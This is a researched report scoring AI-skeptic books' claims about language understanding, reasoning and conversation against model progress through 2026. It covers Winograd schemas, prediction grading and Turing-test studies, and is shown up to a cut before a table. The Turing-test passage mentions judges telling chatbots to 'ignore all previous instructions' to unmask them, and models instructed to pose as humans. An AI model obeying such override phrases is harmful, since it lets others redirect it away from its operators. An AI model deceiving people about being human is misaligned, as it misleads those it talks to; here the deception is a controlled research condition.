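# How the Capability Claims of AI-Skeptic Books Held Up Against Model Progress, 2023–2026

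## The skeptical books and how their claims can be scored

AI skepticism is the view that artificial intelligence can do much less than its makers and the press suggest, or that it will improve more slowly than they expect. Books arguing this date back at least to 1972, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*. A newer group came out between 2019 and 2025, while programs that write text went from research curiosities to mass-market products.

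Much of these books is moral and political argument about surveillance, working conditions and the power of technology companies. They also make capability claims, which are statements about what AI systems can, cannot or will not be able to do. Skeptical authors doubted that machines could understand language, reason, stop inventing facts, keep improving as they grew larger, predict how people's lives will turn out, do the work of professionals or significantly affect the economy. These doubts can be checked against events since publication, though the result depends heavily on what each author meant and what counts as evidence.

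### The six main books

In *Rebooting AI* (2019), cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would not by itself produce machines that understand the world. Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that such systems only generalize from past cases. He wrote that everyday thinking depends on abduction, which means inferring a plausible explanation for a surprising fact, and that nobody knows how to program it.

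*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025; first edition 2022) makes the most sweeping claim, that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that no such system can be modeled mathematically in a way that lets it work inside a computer.

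Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI Snake Oil* in September 2024. They use "snake oil" to mean AI applications that do not work and perhaps cannot, as they explain in *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, a page of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their main target is predictive AI, which forecasts what a person will do or what will happen to them so that a court, hospital or employer can make a decision about them. They say generative AI, which produces text and images, has made huge strides. Marcus, this time writing alone, published *Taming Silicon Valley* the same month. The book is mostly about policy and rests on the premise that generative AI is unreliable.

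The last of the six to be published was *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They write that "AI" is a marketing term, which sellers use when they profit from the belief that a product can do things that in fact require human judgment, perception or creativity.

The third column below lists the best language models publicly available around the time each text was finished. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the GPT models and o1-preview.

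| Book | Published | Best models at the time | Central capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, *Rebooting AI* | 2019 | GPT-2 | Deep learning alone will not give machines common sense or an understanding of what they read |
| Larson, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | 2021 | GPT-3 | Nobody knows how to program abduction, and more data will not supply it |
| Landgrebe and Smith, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* | 2022; second edition 2025 | GPT-3; for the second edition, GPT-4 and its rivals | A machine that equals human intelligence is mathematically impossible |
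| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | September 2024; paperback 2025 | GPT-4 | Advances in fields such as weather forecasting will not carry over to predicting individual lives |
| Marcus, *Taming Silicon Valley* | September 2024 | GPT-4 | Generative AI is unreliable, and larger models of the same kind will not cure it |
| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | 2025 | GPT-4o and o1-preview | Text generators produce language with no thought or intent behind it, and cannot stand in for human judgment |

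Books are finished months before they go on sale, so they can miss important model releases. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, and both of that month's books went on sale within the next two weeks. Bender and Hanna date their writing to late 2024, when a reasoning model was already available. Narayanan and Kapoor updated their book by adding a preface and an epilogue to the paperback.

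The authors also define their subject differently. Bender and Hanna prefer the term "automation" to "AI" and divide it into decisions about people, classification, recommendation, transcription and translation, and the generation of text and images. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI an umbrella term and give predictive and generative systems separate chapters. These distinctions affect the scoring, because a chatbot's success on hard mathematics problems is no evidence that a court can predict which defendants will miss their trial.

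### Terms

A large language model is a neural network (a program with billions of adjustable numbers) that learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions or take actions. Scaling means improving such models by increasing their size, training data and computing power. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact.

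A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train one with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics and programming, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that ended in a correct answer. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in late 2024. It announced the successor, o3, that December and released it in 2025.

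An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It chooses each action based on the result of the last one, so an early mistake can spoil all the later steps.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for comparing systems. Benchmarks become less useful over time through saturation, when the top systems score so high that the test no longer separates them, and contamination, when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. In January 2020, for example, Marcus published a set of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong. Those questions have been online ever since, so any later model may have been trained on them and on other people's answers. A correct answer to one of them is therefore weaker evidence of capability than a correct answer to a new question. Test designers respond by keeping questions secret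 or by writing new ones after a model's training data ends.

### What would refute a claim

Marcus's report on GPT-2 described the system as it was then, so only a demonstration that GPT-2 could answer the questions would have refuted it. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, revisits the same questions, most of which later models answered correctly. The description is still true of GPT-2, but it is no guide to what later models can do.

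Descriptions also go wrong when a writer stops checking what current models can do. In December 2024, the technology critic Ed Zitron wrote that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year. In January 2026, he wrote that models were basically the same as a year earlier. Together, the two statements imply almost no progress since late 2023. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, regards both as plainly false when Zitron made them.

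A forecast that names an outcome and a date fails if the date passes without the outcome. Optimists' forecasts have failed this test too. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points out that this did not happen and that in August 2026 Musk stated a new date, the end of 2027, for superhuman performance at everything digital. Forecasts with no date are safer for the forecaster. In 2023 Marcus suggested that OpenAI might "someday" look like WeWork, the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed, and no single year's results could have proved that wrong. Marcus (2025), in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, lists the prediction as not confirmed and adds that OpenAI is far from out of the woods.

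An impossibility claim says that a kind of machine can never do something. One clear counterexample refutes it, though no number of failures can prove it. People may not agree on what counts as a counterexample. To test Landgrebe and Smith's chapter title "Why machines will not master human language", a reader must first decide what mastery is. Some skeptical arguments allow no counterexample. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, reconstructs Marcus as arguing that GPT has no model of the world because it makes mistakes no human would make, and that even a version that answered every reasoning problem would be something like a giant lookup table. Alexander replies that people may not have world models in the strict sense either, only messy habits of thought that come close to one when they work well. If his reconstruction is fair, test scores cannot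 refute the claim, because it is now about what happens inside the machine rather than what the machine does.

The evidence needed also depends on whether a claim concerns what a system can do at its best or how reliably it performs. Two of Marcus's 25 predictions for 2025 show the difference. He wrote that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage by the end of that year. That is a claim about best performance, so one well-documented run on a fifth task would have refuted it. He also wrote that hallucinations would continue to haunt generative AI. That is a claim about reliability, so a single good answer would not count against it, and a single bad one would be only weak support. Testing it requires an error rate over many ordinary uses and a judgment about how many errors a given job can tolerate.

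He also wrote that AI would replace few if any radiologists. This is a claim about AI's effect on society, and it could hold even if a program read scans better than any radiologist, because hospitals, insurers, regulators and patients all have a say in who does the work. Only employment data can settle it, so a record benchmark score is not evidence against it. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show what the software can do.

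Four verdicts, each given as of December 2026, cover the possible outcomes:

- Upheld: the evidence supports the claim as its authors put it. For an impossibility claim this means only that nobody has yet produced a counterexample.
- Partly upheld: the claim has separable parts and some of them failed, or it holds only for certain tasks or conditions.
- Overtaken: systems now do what the claim ruled out, or the date of a forecast passed with the opposite result. A description that was accurate on publication day can still end up here.
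- Not scorable: the claim names no observation that would count against it, its date lies in the future, or nobody has collected the data.

### One set of predictions, several scores

On March 10, 2024, Marcus, an author of two of the six books, posted seven predictions for that year on social media. They don't come from either book, but they are short and dated, and several people have graded them. Marcus judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3. In 2025, at Marcus's request, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, graded the same list. He compared each prediction with its opposite, asked which fitted the year better, and gave the prediction a mark between 0 and 1. A user of the social network Nostr, lhl, had already marked the first four.

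| Prediction for 2024 | Marcus | Habryka | lhl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4 level models | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) for anyone | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | 1 | – |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 1 | 0 | – |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | 1 | 0.1 | – |
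| Total | 7 of 7 | 3.25 of 7 | 2 of 4 |

Marcus and Habryka largely agree on what happened in 2024, but the score for the prediction of no massive advance depends on which half of it is judged. Habryka judged the main clause and gave no credit. By his account, 2024 was the year of reasoning models, the biggest advance since the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), and OpenAI had published o3's test results before the year ended. lhl also gave no credit, citing scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where o1-mini scored 67.2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 32.5.

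Marcus replied that this was the mark that annoyed him most. He wrote that nearly everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent, that he had taken a risk by denying it, and that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, support his first point. In January 2024 one of them gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear before 2025. OpenAI did not release it until August 2025, so Marcus deserves some credit for his prediction.

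The wording counts against him, though, because he had allowed for a GPT-5 that arrived and disappointed, so the absence of GPT-5 cannot have been the whole test. Otherwise, OpenAI could have made the prediction false by naming o1 GPT-5. Another participant in the discussion proposed a more precise version, that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 through larger-scale training on text. He thought this version would have come true, but that few people he knew would have bet against it. The original prediction is rated "partly upheld" because GPT-5 did not arrive, but a large advance came by another route.

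The count of GPT-4 level models depends on whether one counts individual models or their developers. Habryka counted more than 20 models that the research group Epoch AI lists as trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4, well above Marcus's upper limit of 10. Marcus replied that only about two such models existed when he said they would become common, and that people were surprised to hear it. lhl named models from nine developers besides OpenAI, which makes ten developers, within Marcus's range. Marcus's last prediction has profits "split 7–10 ways", which suggests that he had companies in mind.

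Habryka and Marcus disagreed about which companies' profits should count. Habryka included Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies buy, and noted that it earned more than OpenAI and Anthropic spent on their operations. Marcus had left chip makers out of his own review, and even some participants who sided against him elsewhere agreed that he had plainly meant the companies that build models. Most of those companies had lost money. The two also disagreed about adoption, where the phrase "modest lasting" can mean adoption that is modest and lasts, or adoption of which only a modest part lasts. Habryka saw one of the fastest adoptions of any technology in American history. Marcus objected that trying a product out is not adopting it. One year is too short to show whether adoption lasts, so "not scorable" would have been the right verdict when both men wrote.

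These readings can raise the score from Habryka's 3.25 out of 7 to as much as 5.3 without any change in the facts about 2024. Counting companies instead of models adds 0.65, giving half credit for the missing GPT-5 adds 0.5, and using Marcus's definition of profits adds up to 0.9. Habryka allowed that 4 would be reasonable but considered 5 a serious stretch.

Scores for the same predictions can differ even more widely. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, while Luu, who checked the same predictions, puts the figure at 7%. When Luu scored Zitron, he left out unfalsifiable predictions and those whose date had not yet come. That is sensible, but it means a percentage covers only the part of a writer's output that could already be checked.

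### Grading 2,218 claims by machine

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is a much larger attempt and, to avoid cherry-picking, covers all 474 posts that Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022. Dave Goldblatt had language models extract every testable claim, 2,218 in all, and grade each against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Anthropic's Claude supplied the main grades. Each entry in the file records the claim, its date, its type (descriptive or causal, for instance), its target and a status such as "supported". As a cross-check, ChatGPT grouped the material into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' own documentation.

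Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong where the evidence allowed a check, and that his best work was specific and technical. The results differed by subject. In a discussion of the project on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced on the site frontpage, Goldblatt said that Claude marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucination (about 68) as supported and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble (about 26) as contradicted. He added that the evidence most strongly contradicted the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, which Marcus repeated more often as the contradictory evidence grew.

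The exercise is weak because no human checked the grades. Claude stored its verdicts without reasons or sources, so nobody can trace how it reached them. One critic in the frontpage thread found that Claude had graded as "supported" the claim that Tesla's product names mislead drivers and may cause deaths. Goldblatt answered that evidence for this exists, including federal investigations, but conceded that the dataset contains none of it. He also conceded that the work as a whole is closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict, and that using a language model to grade claims about language models is somewhat circular.

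Human checking would not have fixed the weighting problem, because every claim would still count equally. Another critic in the frontpage thread opened the file and found, among the supported claims, that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. That remark about a faulty picture counts as much toward the total as the claim that deep learning has hit a wall. A writer can raise his score by noting many small, obvious faults, even if his larger conclusion from them is wrong. The overall percentage therefore depends a good deal on what Marcus chose to write about. The breakdown by subject is more useful because it compares similar claims.

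The grades also depend on when they were made, especially for the bubble claims. On November 5, 2026, eight months after Goldblatt's cutoff, Marcus (2026) announced that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he put the fall in the markets at $2.5 trillion. Neither headline establishes that a bubble has burst, but anyone regrading the 63 bubble claims today would have to take that fall into account.

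## Could machines understand everyday language and hold a conversation?

Larson, like Marcus and Davis, held that the methods of the time could not give a machine a real understanding of ordinary language. Landgrebe and Smith went further and claimed that this was impossible with any method.

### Larson and the missing inference

The TechTalks review *Abductive inference* illustrates abduction, or inference to a likely explanation, with someone who steps outside and finds the street wet. The person first guesses that it rained, but the sun is out and the sidewalk is dry. The person then sees a street-washing tanker parked nearby and concludes that it wet the road.

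Larson takes the idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and says people do this constantly, even when they read an ambiguous sentence. In "Can Machines Have Common Sense?", his review of the book for *The New Atlantis*, William Hasselberger borrows an example from the philosopher John Haugeland: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Many readers never notice that "it" could refer to the bathtub.

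A reviewer for the Independent Institute, a think tank, boils the book down to an argument of three lines:

1. Intelligence at the human level, which for Larson largely means understanding language, needs abduction.
2. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
3. So computers lack intelligence at the human level.

The same reviewer points out that Larson never shows that programming abduction is impossible. His argument supports the claim that computers don't think the way we do, but not the stronger claim in the book's subtitle that they can't. As Hasselberger notes, Larson calls human-level AI a scientific unknown. Larson argues that we shouldn't expect it until there is a breakthrough in the theory of inference.

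A further problem with the second line is that language models acquire their skills in training rather than having engineers program them directly. Nobody has ever written a complete grammar of English as a program, yet GPT-2 produced mostly grammatical English in 2019. Not knowing how to program a skill is therefore weak evidence that a trained system lacks it.

Larson answered this by telling TechTalks that machine learning is a form of induction, so the inferences "have to be in the data, so to speak". He added that deduction and induction cannot combine into abduction, because the three are formally distinct. But this classifies how a system learns and doesn't settle what it can do afterwards, which researchers already had a way to test.

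### The Winograd schema

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Readers easily get both right because they know how objects and containers work. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose doctoral thesis contained a similar pair of sentences.

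The designers expected word statistics to fail for two reasons. Examiners picked one sentence of each pair at random, so a rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the nearest noun", gives the same answer for both and is right only half the time. The designers also tried to exclude pairs in which the changed word goes more naturally with one of the nouns. For example, they would have rejected a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so "fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Random guessing would score 50%, while people score around 95%.

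*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI systems beat the test. Vid Kocijan had built the first system that did much better than chance, and Davis had written most of the schemas. Marcus, Davis's co-author on *Rebooting AI*, is also one of the paper's five authors.

Six programs entered the only contest, held in 2016, and the best scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from books. In May 2019 Kocijan's system reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, and in November another team reached 90.1%. The successful systems were all language models trained on large amounts of text, and some were then trained further on sentences like those in the test.

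Machines had scored above 90% on Winograd schemas more than a year before Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2021. In a thread about the book on the forum of Numenta, an AI company, one reader called the schemas Larson's main example and suspected that the usual delay in publishing had left him out of date.

Publishing delays cannot explain what Larson said at a technology conference in November 2021, two years after the 90.1% result. Casey Luskin's report on the talk, Mind Matters' *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* (2021), describes many examples of ambiguous pronouns on which computers supposedly get stuck because they cannot infer what the pronouns refer to. The report gives no test scores and mentions no progress on the problem. Other skeptics were also behind. Three months after the 90.1% result, an unsigned Mind Matters article,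 *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth* (2020), still cited a score of about 60% as proof that AI systems had no common sense at all.

### Whether passing the test meant anything

Kocijan and colleagues accept the scores but deny that these demonstrate common sense. They argue that the test met two of its three aims, being easy for people and easy to grade, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. They blame their own assumption in designing it that, because people use their knowledge of trophies and suitcases to interpret the pronoun, a machine would have to do the same.

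Some of the schemas were faulty. Another team of researchers had found in 2018 that simple word associations reveal the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and "it" needs repairing, which people say far more often of roofs than of trees. But these faults are too few to explain the results. A program that got all 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would average about 57%. A program that scores 90.1% must get at least 209 of the other 236 right, which is 89%.

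Training on similar sentences is a more serious concern, because a system may learn to handle only this kind of puzzle. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who changed the task, the training and the scoring to remove shortcuts and saw performance drop significantly. Kocijan and colleagues add that these experiments covered only systems with supervised training, in which people supply the right answers, and not the later models that succeeded without it. They also report that models that choose the correct noun often cannot choose the correct explanation.

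Researchers raised this objection before machines passed the test, which is some evidence that the reply is fair and not an attempt to change the test after the fact. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for the schemas and learn nothing about understanding. Other researchers made similar objections over the next four years. Kocijan and colleagues write openly that these critics were right and that their own arguments for the test had failed.

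But while machines were still failing, the designers thought that a score clearly above 50% would be a significant step toward understanding. As late as April 2020, five months after the 90.1% result, *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) described the schemas as "in principle requiring a deep understanding" of a text. The same five people wrote the 2022 paper, so it was a change of mind for them.

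The new position is still reasonable as a view of common sense in general. A few hundred multiple-choice questions about pronouns cannot cover everything people know about the world, and a system's failure on a test can be informative even if passing it is not. This also explains why Davis kept using schemas against chatbots. In an exchange with Saraswat about a wrong answer from ChatGPT, Davis insisted that a system has to answer correctly when asked straightforwardly, not after people have tried one prompt after another until something works.

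The reply is a much weaker defense of Larson, who said that understanding language requires abduction and gave ambiguous pronouns as an example. Either language models can do some abduction, or they solved the sentences without it and pronouns were a bad example. Hasselberger had noticed this weakness by the summer of 2021. He wrote in The New Atlantis that interpreting an ambiguous sentence has a well-defined goal, so one could imagine training an algorithm to do it. Researchers had done so two years earlier.

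Larson's claim that machines cannot work out such sentences is overtaken, and was already out of date when his book appeared. The claim that human-level intelligence requires abduction is not scorable, because philosophers still disagree about exactly what abduction is.

### A page from a children's book

Marcus and Davis set a broader task in "If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?", the fourth chapter of *Rebooting AI* (2019). They took a passage from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet full of money in the street and asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with $1,500 in it. He snatches the wallet, counts the bills twice and concludes with relief that the boy did not steal any.

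*Rebooting AI* then asks five questions about the story. Why did Thompson slap his pocket? Before Almanzo spoke, did Thompson know his wallet was gone? What does Almanzo mean by "this" when he asks "Is this it?" Who almost lost $1,500? Was all the money still in the wallet?

Wilder does not state the answer to the first question. A reader has to know that people usually keep wallets in their pockets, that they can drop things without noticing, and that you can feel through the cloth whether a pocket is empty. From this the reader infers that Thompson believed he had his wallet until Almanzo's question made him doubt it, and that he slapped his pocket to check.

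Marcus and Davis wrote in 2019 that no AI could reliably answer questions like these. In November 2018, they tried four simpler ones on a leading model that the Allen Institute for AI had put online. The model got the amount of money and the owner right, but it answered "counted the money" when asked what was in the wallet, and it named Thompson as the person who found it.

This was an accurate description of 2018. *Rebooting AI* also predicted that deep learning would not solve the problem. The book argued that deep learning is good at correlations but has no direct way to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, or to bring in background knowledge. For that reason, it claimed, a deep learning system could never form a picture of the scene, and one could not even ask the system what would have happened if Thompson had felt a bulge in his pocket. The book treated machine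 reading as possible, but only with the help of older techniques in which programmers represent facts and relations explicitly.

Part of this forecast failed within months. The chapter discusses a sentence from a Winograd schema in which Elsie phones her aunt "but she didn't answer", and Marcus and Davis write that deep learning "can't even begin to tackle this sort of problem". The page proofs are dated May 16, 2019, the same month as Kocijan's score of 72.5%, and the record on Winograd schemas passed 90% before the end of the year.

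The five questions about Almanzo are no longer a good test, because Davis put the chapter on his university website and later models may have been trained on it. The book gives another reason to distrust single examples. In August 2018, Google Translate used the wrong French verb for an electrician who "works on Sundays". By March 2019 it used the right one, but still used the wrong one if the sentence had no final period. A convincing test has to use new questions and vary the wording.

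Conversation with strangers comes closer to this, since nobody can prepare for the questions. In an experiment from early 2025, described at the end of this section, people messaged GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes about whatever they liked, and most took it for a human. They would soon have noticed if the model had lost track of what "this" and "it" referred to. Marcus has raised his own standard since 2019, from questions about a single page in *Rebooting AI* to whole novels and films in his bet with Brundage.

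Other remarks in the chapter have aged in the same way. Marcus and Davis called it "just fantasy" that someone might ask Alexa to compare how two newspapers cover the president, and people now make such requests of chatbots every day. The models that answer them are neural networks trained on text, the approach the chapter ruled out, so its forecast about deep learning has been overtaken. Marcus and Davis's demand for reliability still has force when it comes to how often a model gets a text wrong.

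### The argument from mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith's claim does not depend on any particular technology. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, sets out their reasoning step by step in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). Slightly shortened, it runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
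2. The only way to engineer a machine with comparable intelligence is to emulate that system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behavior.
3. Mathematics cannot provide such a model for a complex system.
4. So no machine can equal human intelligence, let alone exceed it.

The third step relies on two properties of complex systems. Such systems are non-ergodic, which means that averaging their behavior over time and space loses information, and non-Markovian, which means that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. The authors conclude that no predictive model fits the data these systems produce. They do not always require perfect predictions, only predictions accurate enough for the task at hand, as Simon (2023) explains in a review.

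They apply the argument directly to language. Rapaport quotes them as calling mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, and as denying that machines can achieve it. People can converse, they argue, because they share knowledge and form intentions as they go along, while no mathematical model can predict how a conversation will go. In their view, a system can't learn conversation from examples either, because "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". Each conversation develops differently, so past ones are not a representative sample of future ones.

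Rapaport finds a gap in the third step. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no known type of mathematical model will work, and he sees no proof that a new type is impossible. Smith nearly conceded this when the first edition appeared. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." Such a revolution may be unlikely, but barriers that new mathematics could remove do not show that the task is impossible.

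The second step is weaker still, because a machine might produce intelligent behavior in some other way even if nobody can model the brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the inner workings of a system, from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. A pocket calculator, for example, gets the same sums as an accountant without working the way the accountant's brain does. Rapaport says most AI researchers aim for simulation.

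He also asks why a machine would need to predict a conversation to take part in one. People can't predict what their friends will say next, but they still talk to them. A language model does make predictions, but they are looser, since any of several sensible replies will do. It bases each reply on as much of the conversation so far as fits in its memory, so the dependence on earlier steps that Landgrebe and Smith emphasize is no obstacle in a short chat.

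Their remaining point, about training material, does not rely on emulating the brain. If past conversations are no guide to new ones, a model trained on old text should break down when a stranger talks to it freely, and experimenters can check whether it does.

### Turing tests

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, and for decades machines did badly at it. The organizers of the Loebner Prize, an annual competition in which programs tried to fool expert judges, never awarded the grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at a Royal Society event that it was human. It posed as a Ukrainian teenager with imperfect English, which excused its odd replies, and Larson called it a fraud.

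Language models did better. In a large online game in which people chatted briefly with a person or a model, players recognized the model only 60% of the time. In a later study, people judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations. Both were two-party tests, in which the judge talks to a single partner and has no second one for comparison.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's harder three-party version. The judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to decide which was the person. The experimenters recruited 126 psychology students and then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They analyzed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

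The study tested GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions. The basic instructions told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona instructions also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

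| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passes if its share is not significantly below 50%, meaning that judges do no better than chance. With the persona, both models passed in both groups. With the basic instructions, both clearly failed among the students, but their results on Prolific were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. ELIZA's 23% shows that the judges were paying attention, but they still mistook this very crude program for the human in almost a quarter of its games.

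The persona invites comparison with Goostman, because people expect less of a shy teenager than of an eloquent adult. But GPT-4.5 had to compete directly with a real person in every game, which would have made it harder to dodge questions as Goostman did. The persona also offset chatbots' tendency to know too much. Some of the judges' most accurate verdicts were based on a partner not knowing something that any AI should know. A low score without the persona can therefore reflect excessive knowledge or politeness rather than a failure to understand.

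*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), a critique of short tests that discusses the earlier GPT-4 study, points out that a machine should never score above 50%, since a perfect imitation would leave the judge guessing. By that standard, GPT-4.5's 73% shows that it was distinguishable from people, and that the judges drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. The persona matched their idea of how a person writes in a chat window better than the actual people did.

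The judges' methods also limit what the result proves. Most judges made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate judges said something bizarre to see how the partner would react, or tried tricks such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Expert judges with an hour to question their partners would be harder to fool than students with five minutes.

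Hasselberger argued in 2021 that conversation draws on ideas such as love, guilt and grief, which people understand from experience, and that a machine that cares about nothing lacks this basis. Half of the games in Jones and Bergen's study included questions about feelings, opinions, humor or experiences. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine. Models may well lack the basis Hasselberger describes, but people could not detect its absence in a short written exchange.

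The result is awkward for Landgrebe and Smith because models trained on old text held unscripted conversations with strangers, and nobody had emulated a brain. If the standard is accuracy sufficient for the task at hand, the models met it for this task. Landgrebe and Smith could correctly answer that a few minutes of chat is far from mastery of language, since no participant had to negotiate a contract or remember a promise from the month before. But they treat mastery as sufficient for general intelligence, so conceding that machines have it would mean giving up their whole thesis, which gives them a strong reason to set a high standard. The claim that machines cannot hold an open conversation is overtaken for short written exchanges. The claim about mastery is not scorable until someone specifies how long the conversation has to last and what the speakers have to accomplish.

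Landgrebe and Smith kept their core argument in the second edition of 2025. In its description of the book, the publisher says that the arguments "apply already" to large language models such as ChatGPT, and still asks why people's dealings with AI, for example on the phone with their bank, are so unsatisfactory. Such examples can show that the models of the day fell short of human intelligence, but they do not answer Rapaport's point that modeling a brain is different from reproducing what it does.

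Larson still writes about the subject in his newsletter, Colligo, and elsewhere. In August 2024 he compared the most advanced language model with a five-year-old in an article listed on his Nautilus page. His next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with the investor Chee-We Ng, is listed for publication in May 2027. According to the publisher's summary, Larson and Ng want AI that supports human judgment instead of imitating it. The summary still describes most leading models as "statistical induction at scale".

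## Could language models reason and do mathematics?

Bender and Hanna deny that there is any thought behind a chatbot's answers. In *The AI Con* they call a language model a "synthetic text extruding machine", a label that LLRX's *Book Review* dismisses as a made-up pejorative. They also use "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote, for a program that strings words together by probability without meaning anything. They attribute the appearance of thought to readers, who find it hard not to imagine a mind behind fluent text. Marcus focuses more on performance, arguing in *Taming Silicon Valley* that language models imitate patterns in text and so cannot reason reliably.

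Correct answers can refute the claim that language models cannot produce long, correct reasoning, but not the claim that whatever the models do is not reasoning. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 seemed to support both claims.

### School problems with altered details

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. By 2024 the best models got about 95% right, but the questions had been public since 2021 and could have been in the training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered by turning 100 of the questions into templates. They filled each template with 50 different sets of names and numbers, keeping the solution steps the same, and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models.

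Scores varied from one set to the next, and most models did worse than on the original questions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers, most of them at Apple, then added conditions that change the answer. In a separate test, they added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count toward the total, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185.

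The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two small models, Phi-3-mini and Gemma2-9b-it, and for two of the best models of the time.

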